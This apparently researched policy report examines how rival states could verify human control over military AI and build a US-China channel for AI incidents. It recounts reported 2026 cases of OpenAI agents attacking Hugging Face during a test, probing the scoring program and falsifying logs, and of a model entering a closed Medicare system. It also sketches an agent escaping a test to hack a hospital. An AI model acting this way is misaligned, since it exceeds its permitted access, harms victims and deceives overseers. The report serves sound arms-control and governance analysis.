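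Whether an officer can refuse depends on what she sees and how many decisions she faces, so inspectors would need to examine the software that informs her decision as well as the launcher. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for linking forces across the services, in which AI sorts incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the strategy's five lines of work is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same system.

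A state can pass an inspection and then install a different program, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. The 1994 missile promise had a similar weakness, because crews could reverse it within minutes.

The wording of the promise also affects how hard it is to check. A signed order would show that a human was "involved", as Bessent put it, but not that the person could have refused. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states and experts differ on how. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice. The two governments would have to agree on what inspectors should look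 for before inspections could begin.

### Declarations, doctrine and exercises

A declaration is the easiest method and discloses almost nothing about a country's military systems. It shows what a government is willing to say in public, but it is not evidence of what happens in a command post. Comparing declarations can still reveal differences between governments. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2022 British strategy that promised "human political control" of nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in the systems around them. It also quotes a November 2025 Chinese white paper that called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. The Chinese statement covers more weapons but doesn't specify which ones are relevant.

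Exchanging doctrine manuals would reveal more, because they set out who may give an order and what that person must check first. An American officer could learn from a Chinese manual whether a missile battery's crew may reject an AI recommendation, but not whether crews follow the manual or whether a secret annex replaces it in wartime. China would also give up more secrecy in the exchange, because it has published less about its military rules than the Pentagon has.

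An observed exercise lets outsiders watch people make decisions. Suppose officers from Norland visit a Sorland frigate and watch its crew handle ten simulated attackers in ten minutes. The officer in charge spends a minute on each and rejects two of the software's recommendations, which looks like human control. In a war, 100 attackers might arrive in the same ten minutes, leaving six seconds for each, and the crew might switch to automatic fire. The visitors would have seen only how the crew behaves when there are few attackers and the crew knows it is being watched.

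The host could make the exercise more revealing by planting mistakes, such as ten friendly aircraft among 100 targets that the software recommends. If the officers approve all 100, their approval is no check on the software, but if they refuse eight of the ten friendly aircraft, they are exercising real control, at least at that speed. The test would also show a rival how fast the crew works, how many targets overwhelm it and which decoys fool it, so a navy might well run it for its own benefit without letting foreign observers watch.

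### A firing circuit that needs a person

Hardware can help show that software cannot fire a weapon alone. In the simplest design, the firing circuit passes through a switch that a person must hold closed, and no wire runs from the computer to the switch. The computer can track a target and recommend a shot, but it cannot complete the circuit. Harack and colleagues describe how a neutral expert could study the design of such a weapon, and perhaps the weapon itself, to confirm that the AI has no access to the firing function. Someone would then have to repeat the check in some form for every weapon of that type.

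The main advantage of the switch is that a software update cannot remove it. A mechanic could still remove it, but a later inspection, an informer or the wreckage of a captured weapon might reveal the change.

A closed switch does not prove that a person considered the decision to fire. An officer could tape it down at the start of a patrol, or a state could connect it to a radio and let a distant program send the signal to fire. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this gap but think the limit would still matter, because the weapon would have to stay in contact with a remote system, which is hard to guarantee in a war. The inspection would also expose wiring, sensors and other features unrelated to the promise.

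A state could instead show that a weapon's computer lacks the memory, processing power or electricity to choose targets. This would suit only weapons that the state is willing to keep simple, and more efficient software might later allow the same computer to choose targets.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a more flexible method, in which a secure processor would let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which this processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and destroys its secret keys if someone breaks in. The qualification "in some sense" is important because a processor can confirm that an approval signal arrived, but not whether the person who sent it had any grounds to refuse.

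Inspection is easier when permitted and forbidden weapons look different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to argue that states should make it easier to tell military AI systems from civilian ones, or permitted systems from restricted ones. Two drones of the same model may differ only in their software, so a photograph would not show which one waits for a person's approval.

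### Checking a program after an update

A program's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, and changing a single line of the program changes the fingerprint. Norland could examine one version of Sorland's launch software, record its fingerprint and later ask Sorland to display the fingerprint of the software running on a frigate. But Sorland could write software that displays the approved fingerprint while the frigate runs something else, so the display would need hardware that both sides trust.

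In the least speculative verification method that Harack and colleagues describe, both sides watch technicians load an approved AI model onto a weapon. The weapon encrypts the model with a key that exists only in its own hardware. An inspector could later test the weapon, or even its wreckage, to confirm that nobody had changed the model, without being able to read the model itself. Harack and colleagues know of no such hardware or facilities, and estimate that building them might take several years of focused work if all goes well.

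A stricter version would tie one model permanently to one weapon and forbid updates. Inspectors would have no new versions to review, but a navy that found a dangerous fault in its software could not repair it. If the agreement allowed updates, inspectors would have to keep up with them. If Sorland released a new version every two weeks and each review took a month, the inspectors would fall further behind with every release.

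### Sealed logs

A log can provide evidence about what happened in a particular attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that secure records can help to prove that a person controlled an attack by an armed uncrewed vehicle. A sealed log would work in four steps:

1. When a weapon engages a target, its computer stores the time, the sensor data, the software's recommendation and what the operator did.
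2. The computer calculates a short code from this record and sends only the code to the other country or to a neutral body.
3. The full record stays at home, where foreigners cannot read it.
4. Months or years later, an inspector asks for the record and calculates the code again. If anyone has altered the record, the codes will not match.

Harack and colleagues consider proper use of a weapon the hardest thing for a state to prove, but they note that logging needs no speculative technology. The delay protects operations that are still under way, but it also makes the rival wait for an answer. A state could also send its codes in daily or weekly bundles to keep its rival from counting its weapons. Storage may be a problem for a weapon that patrols for months.

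An accurate log would be good evidence of how long an officer spent on each approval. If she approved 500 targets in a row and took two seconds over each, she had no real chance to refuse. But the codes show only that nobody changed the record afterwards, not that it was accurate when the computer made it. A program could approve a target and log the approval under an officer's name. Even a fingerprint reader on the button wouldn't show whether the officer had read the screen. The records would also reveal how far the sensors reach, how the unit fights and where it makes mistakes.

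### What sixty entries can show

Suppose Sorland's fleet logs 10,000 decisions in a year, on patrol and in drills. Each entry records that an officer approved or refused a target, but 5 per cent of the entries are false because the software acted alone. Norland's inspector draws 60 entries at random and can check each one against a record Sorland does not control, such as Norland's radar record of the encounter.

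Each entry the inspector checks has a 95 per cent chance of being true, so the chance that all 60 are true is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry after checking fewer than one in a hundred entries. That would be enough to deter cheating in most cases in the repeated game.

The inspector must choose the 60 entries after Sorland has handed over its codes. Otherwise, Sorland could correct those entries before she sees them. Harack and colleagues suggest the same order for random checks on AI models in data centres.

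The result depends on the log being complete and on the inspector being able to check whatever she draws. The table shows what happens when these conditions change.

| Sorland's log | Chance that 60 draws reveal a false entry |
|---|---|
| 5% of entries are false, and the inspector can check all of them | 95% |
| 1% are false, and she can check all of them | 45% |
| 5% are false, and she can check only a random half of the log | 78% |
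| 5% are false, and those are the ones she cannot check | 0% |
| Sorland leaves out every decision that the software made alone | 0% |

The two cases at the bottom are the most worrying because a state that wanted to cheat would aim for them. Sorland would often know which encounters Norland's radar had covered, and could let its software act alone only in the others. Or it could keep the automatic launches out of the log, so that all 60 entries the inspector drew would be true. Numbering the entries would reveal a deletion, but not a launch that the computer had never recorded.

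To find missing entries in a log, Norland needs to compare it with a count of something else. If a Sorland frigate leaves port with 90 missiles and returns with 80, its log should contain ten launches. This check works, but it reveals how many missiles the frigate carries. Norland has nothing similar to count when software removes a hospital from a list of protected sites or when an officer approves a recommendation without reading it.

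A navy that keeps its promise can still have errors in its log. If faulty clocks and typing mistakes make 1 per cent of entries wrong, the same inspection has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one. The two governments would have to agree beforehand how many errors, and of what kind, amount to a breach.

### Inspection with restricted access

Most of these methods eventually require an inspector to enter a place normally closed to foreigners. With restricted access, the two sides agree in advance on what she may see, and the host covers or removes the rest. A ship's crew might show her a launcher's firing switch and the cable behind it while a screen hides the radar console. She could confirm how that launcher works on that day, but she could miss a second control room the host never mentioned. Even with these limits, she would learn the ship's layout and perhaps who made its components.

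Software could replace some inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. There, a program that both sides had examined would check Sorland's records and release only the result, for example that 58 of the 60 entries complied. A program could apply a rule that an officer must have at least 20 seconds, but it would struggle with a rule that she must have good grounds to refuse. Human experts could judge that better but would learn about Sorland's operations, crews and equipment as they worked.

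Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. This is more plausible for data centres than for weapons, which were the notable exception to the Oxford study's generally hopeful findings. The study deliberately assumed difficult conditions for verification, such as militaries using AI for very sensitive work. These assumptions make its favourable findings more reliable, but may make the prospects for verifying simple or older weapons look worse than they are.

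Experience with nuclear agreements gives some reason to start verification before the methods are complete. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) studies three types of nuclear agreement and recommends that states build an initial, incomplete system for checking AI, with enough legal authority for governments to close its gaps quickly once they want to. The paper is mainly about AI development on thousands of chips, but its advice also suits human control of military AI. For instance, two navies could begin by checking the firing switches on one class of ship and leave the software for later.

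### Why large AI models are easier to check

Governments could more easily check compliance with rules on training or running large AI models, because this work needs equipment that is hard to hide. Developers train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips over several months. Very few factories can make these chips, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can make another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

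Chips already in use are harder to find. In work cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, located the sites of about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and access to building permits would probably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says inspectors can check limits on research only on the chips they monitor, not in a small secret data centre.

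Knowing where the chips are does not show how they are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 18 experts, describes six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle confirm compliance by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of what it runs | Unsolved security problems; states may distrust the supplier |
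| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did | Unsolved technical problems; needs a separate trusted computer cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
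| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | Other countries cannot easily confirm it |

The sensor layer works much like an audit. If power meters suggest that a data centre did 1,000 hours of work and the operator has declared 800, 200 hours are unexplained. An inspector also has to confirm that the declared work took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one method, proof of learning, in which a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspector repeats the training from one copy and checks that it produces a later one.

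Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. They expect new security features inside chips to take several years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and data centres would have to replace many of the old ones. They judge that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

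Later work has produced more detailed plans. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would use network taps to record an AI cluster's traffic for later checking. The design is schematic, which suggests that this layer was still at an early stage a year after the Oxford study. The estimate of several months could still be right, because it assumed a focused effort.

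These methods would help much less with verifying human control. A program that recognises enemy ships might run on a single chip inside a missile, which is far too small for satellites or power meters to be useful. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small AI models are often enough for narrow military tasks. Even if a military ran a large model in a monitored data centre, inspectors could confirm which model it was and what it recommended, but not what an officer did with the recommendation. Network taps could perhaps show that the data centre never sent a firing order directly to a launcher.

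The verification layers that rely on people transfer better to military AI. A navy that openly took its officers out of firing decisions would have to retrain thousands of sailors, any of whom might reveal the change. Whistleblowers are less likely to reveal a hidden automatic mode that only a few programmers know about.

### Whether an unverified promise is worth having

States sometimes accept promises they cannot check. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. A promise of human control over nuclear launches may be closer to the biological case, since a state would gain little by secretly breaking it. But a secretly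 automated fleet might win a battle, so states have more reason to demand proof of human control over conventional weapons.

Supporters of an unverified promise value it as a shared norm. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, urged China and Russia to match American, British and French statements that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He called this an "extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China affirmed the principle in Lima six months later. This shows that a norm can spread without inspectors, though joining this one required no known change in China's forces. Once a government has stated the norm, its officers can cite it when objecting to a new weapon, and other governments can cite it in protests. The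 Arms Control Association would like the major nuclear powers to go further by making a formal, ideally binding, commitment and holding technical talks on automated "firebreaks".

The main objection to an unverified promise is that it invites false confidence. Suppose one of Norland's helicopters loses its radio near a Sorland frigate. The pilot trusts Sorland's promise that the frigate fires only when an officer decides to, so he flies closer to signal with his lights, expecting somebody on board to hesitate. The frigate is in automatic mode and shoots him down. If Sorland had promised nothing, he would have kept his distance. Politicians can make a similar mistake on a larger scale if they treat an unchecked promise as fact, as American officials did with the 1994 targeting promise. They may then stop funding research on how to check it.

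A government can reduce this danger by welcoming the promise but still ordering its crews to assume that foreign weapons may fire automatically. That protects the pilot, but it gives up most of the reassurance the promise was meant to provide, and Norland's admirals may keep automating their own ships just in case. The danger is greater with conventional weapons than with nuclear ones, because captains and pilots act every day on what they expect a foreign crew to do.

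## What a working channel for AI incidents needs

An incident channel requires less of two rival governments than verification does, because neither has to let the other inspect its weapons or software. One government only has to tell the other that something has gone wrong. But it must first find out, and in the two best-known AI incidents of 2026, even the company whose software caused the problem was slow to notice.

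### What the announcements leave open

The September texts each cover the channel in one sentence. They are Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints almost in full. The fact sheet is much more specific about coal: China will import at least 10 million metric tons in each of 2027 and 2028.

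In talks before the summit, the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as threats to national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes two kinds of notice that could be sent. A government might report a rogue AI that it had detected anywhere in the world, or it might report that one of its own autonomous systems had done something the other government could mistake for an attack. The second kind is much harder to send, because it means admitting to a rival that the government had lost control of its own system.

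In November Bessent also said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected the two to exchange practice on testing models before release. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list testing. Such an exchange would help the channel, because people who have compared how they test for runaway behaviour will recognise it sooner in a message. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A channel between two governments is well within that limit, but he might think that a shared definition of an incident that companies had to follow went beyond it.

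Public statements leave four things open:

- **The threshold.** Neither government has published what counts as an incident.
- **The staff.** Nobody knows which office in either capital would send or receive a warning.
- **The deadline.** "Promptly" could mean an hour or a month.
- **What follows.** The government that receives a warning has no agreed next step, and the one that sends it has no stated duty to provide more information.

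### Two incidents and their delays

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test, according to the company's technical report of August. The agents had also falsified logs to try to hide their actions, according to the Reuters account in VOA.

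METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Nobody had ordered an attack. A security team at Hugging Face could hardly have guessed this, and a foreign ministry would have found it even harder.

Disclosure took longer in the Australian case. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public. OpenAI has reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The company learned of the breach in August and told the government of Australia, a close American ally, on 10 September, between ten days and about six weeks later.

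The victim was the first to know about the July attack on Hugging Face, and the company was the first to know about the Medicare incident. A channel that carried only warnings would have been useless in the first days of the Hugging Face attack, because the American government did not yet know there was anything to warn about. The channel should therefore also carry questions. A government whose hospital is under attack needs to be able to ask whether the attacking software comes from a laboratory in the other country, and to get an answer within hours.

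### Whether companies must report

Paul Triolo's first condition was that each government require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. No known US federal law places this duty on AI developers in general. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

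The law defines such an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, with the threshold set at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

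The false logs in the Hugging Face attack might meet that last description, though OpenAI's lawyers could dispute both conditions. The Medicare breach probably meets none of the descriptions, since nobody is known to have been harmed. Even a report that the law requires goes to an emergency office in California, which may pass it to the federal government but does not have to. New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but those reports will also go to a state government.

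China's deadlines are much shorter. Under cybersecurity incident rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident above a set level of severity, and most other network operators have four. But the rules mainly cover the network that suffers the incident. A Chinese hospital would have to report a break-in, but it is less clear that a Chinese AI company would have to report that its agent had broken into a hospital abroad while the company's own network ran normally. Chinese officials can probably get answers from a company without a specific law, but only if they know which company to ask.

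Under these laws, the two governments would learn different things at different times. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, the Chinese government might hear from the hospital within hours, while the American government might wait two weeks for a report or never receive one. The American government would then seem to be hiding an incident it did not know about.

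Reporting rules are a good example of the steps that Sam Bresnick, the Georgetown researcher, said each country can take within its own system. Congress could require companies to send a short first notice within 24 hours of a suspected escape, without asking anything of China. Some notices would be about events that turned out to be harmless. Companies would also want protection from lawsuits based on what they wrote in the first day, when they knew least.

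### Severity and a shared threshold

Once a report arrives, someone has to decide whether it is serious enough to tell a rival. In the United States, it isn't obvious who would decide. The Treasury leads the dialogue, while the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon all handle parts of AI security policy, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. If all four must agree, a warning could take days. Letting one official send the first message alone would be faster, but that official would sometimes send a warning that the others regretted.

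Specialists expect different thresholds. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally hacking a hospital and disabling it. The table applies these two ideas and the American proposal of September to three cases, assuming in each that the victim was in the other country.

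| Threshold | An attack like the one on Hugging Face | A breach like the one at Medicare | A hospital shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes |
| A threat to national security | Perhaps | Perhaps, since the system belonged to a government | Unclear |

Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply but could produce many messages. Suppose AI agents make 300 unauthorised entries across the border a year, three of which do serious damage. Staff would receive about six notices a week, and one about a hospital might wait behind five about copied web pages. Chan's standard avoids this problem, but a laboratory often cannot tell on the first day how much harm its agent has done.

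A workable threshold would use facts that staff know early, such as what kind of system the agent has entered and whether the agent is still running. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University calls for safeguards around critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care. If the threshold covered the same sectors, an agent inside a power company or a hospital could justify an immediate call, whatever it had done there, and minor cases could go into a monthly list.

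Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. No government will use the line to announce an attack it has ordered, so the second category makes more sense for attacks by criminals or other third parties. Those are easier to report because the government reporting them isn't admitting wrongdoing. Sisson said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure.

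### Who answers, and what they may pass on

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would need to be on duty at all hours, because 5 p.m. on a winter Friday in Washington is 6 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, are a model for this and remain open around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, recommends following that model while avoiding its limitations.

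A duty officer also needs to know what to report. A standard form in both languages could have fields for the time of the incident, the internet addresses involved, the kind of system affected and whether the agent is still active. The officer could also mark the act as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, the three answers BOL News suggests a military hotline could supply. "Under investigation" may be the most useful, since it lets an officer send a warning before she knows the cause.

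The officer who receives the form also needs a procedure. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack. At a minimum, the receiving side could confirm receipt of the message, pass the addresses to the victim and say when it will call back. The sending side could promise an update every six hours until the agent has stopped.

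Jiang also wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to step in. One country's defensive software might respond to a suspicious signal, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. He is right about the danger, but a hotline is a poor remedy if the exchange lasts only seconds. To manage the first minute, both armed forces would need to have set limits beforehand on what their software may do on its own. The hotline could then help officials decide whether to stop or go on, if someone answered it. Experts have questioned how well the existing military line would work in a fast crisis.

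Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, depending on how the two sides handle sensitive material. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. A warning could include the addresses and times, for example, but not the model's design, its training or the instructions it was following. Each side could also promise to use warnings only for defence and not to publish them for 90 days. Neither could enforce the promise, but a government that published a warning to embarrass its rival would probably not receive another.

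### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American laboratory is testing a model's hacking skills on practice targets, and the agent finds a way onto the open internet. At nine on a Monday morning in January it enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, in western China, and disables the system that stores patients' scans. With the rules as they stand, the warning could go like this:

1. **Monday morning.** The hospital reports the failure to the Chinese authorities within hours. The warning could stall here if its technicians took the break-in for an ordinary fault.
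2. **Monday night.** Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in the United States. They have no agreed way to ask whose it is, and some of them suspect the American government.
3. **Wednesday.** The laboratory discovers what its agent did. It would take longer if the agent had altered the logs. The company's lawyers then find that no patient is known to have been hurt, so the law may not require a report.
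4. **Thursday.** The laboratory tells the federal testing centre anyway. Officials there ask the Treasury and the National Security Council, which cannot agree whether a foreign hospital is a matter of national security.
5. **Friday, five in the afternoon.** Washington sends a message. It is early Saturday in Beijing, and the official who should read it is at home.
6. **The weekend.** A duty officer finds the message but does not know whether he may show it to the hospital.

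Almost five days would pass between the break-in and the message, and the agent could keep working for the first two or three. With the missing parts in place, the same case might take less than a day. Beijing would send its question at ten on Monday night, nine in the morning in Washington. An American duty officer would pass it to the main laboratories, which would have six hours to search their records. The laboratory responsible for the agent would find it and switch it off, and the answer would reach Beijing around four on Tuesday morning, 19 hours after the break-in. This depends on the laboratory finding its own agent that quickly, which took OpenAI about a week in July.

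If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computer systems, the channel would have different weak points. It would be unclear whether the Chinese company had to report the break-in, and an official might fear blame if he told his superiors about it. A question from Washington would give him a reason to investigate.

### What a warning gives away

A government that reports that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network also reveals that one of its laboratories has a model capable of doing so. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times, and an official who shares that view may prefer not to report the incident. Withholding the report conceals little if the victim has already detected the break-in, because the victim's investigators have the evidence in their own network.

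A government is more tempted to stay silent when the victim has noticed nothing. The AI agent may have used a flaw in hospital software that nobody else knew about, and a full warning would reveal it to the rival's hackers, who could use it against any American hospitals that run the same software. The government could instead tell the software's maker at once, send the rival only the addresses to block, and disclose the flaw once a fix is ready. The foreign hospital would remain partly exposed for some days, but it would be better off than with no warning, and the sender would reveal very little.

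A warning also reveals that a laboratory's containment failed. A rival could use the news in propaganda or study the failure for ways to steal the model. Beijing could also suspect that American questions about a Chinese laboratory's accidents are meant to hold back Chinese competition. KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports that a Chinese government spokesperson saw that motive when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Requiring each side to answer the same questions on the same form would ease that worry, because neither could easily turn the channel into an inspection of the other.

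Warnings can also be false. An honest officer may send a false warning because an agent has falsified the logs she relies on. A dishonest government could hack a power company and then blame a runaway agent. It could also invent an incident to get a hospital to disconnect its network, or attach a "repair" to its warning that contained an attack.

Some of these tricks have simple defences. The receiving side should accept only facts it can check, never install software from the sender, and keep defending the network while it checks. A claim that an attack was an accident can also be partly tested, because hostile traffic should stop soon after a laboratory switches off its agent. If the traffic continues for a day, the claim looks doubtful, although an agent that had copied itself elsewhere could also keep going. A government can tell the same lie to the press without a channel, but a dated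 message at least commits it to one version, and it would struggle to be believed if it reported a third such accident in a year.

The more serious risk is that officials trust a truthful warning too much. If Washington reports an accident and Beijing relaxes, a real attack the following week could do more damage. A warning should make immediate retaliation less likely without making either side less vigilant, and the two governments should write that into the procedure.

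### Signs an outsider could look for

Most messages on the channel would be secret, so outsiders could not judge it by its use. They could look for four signs that the two governments had built it:

- **Named contact points.** Each government would name the office that answers, though not necessarily the people in it.
- **Test calls.** Staff would exchange a practice message on a regular schedule, and the governments would report that they had done so.
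- **A published threshold.** Even a short one, such as any AI agent found in the other country's hospitals or power grid, would tell companies what to look for.
- **A meeting calendar.** Officials would fix dates in advance to review how the channel had worked.

Test calls would be the best evidence of the four, because a government can name an office without staffing it. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point in their title, which says the two capitals "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Once a year, the governments could publish how many calls they made and how long the other side took to answer, without revealing anything about an incident. An average of 20 minutes would be reassuring, while nine hours would suggest that the office wasn't staffed around the clock.

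The two governments can give this kind of detail when they choose. China's commerce ministry published the date of the Board of Trade's first meeting, The Straits Times reported. Much less detail is available on AI. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but no contact point, test call or threshold is known to have followed, and no report confirms that the November round took place.
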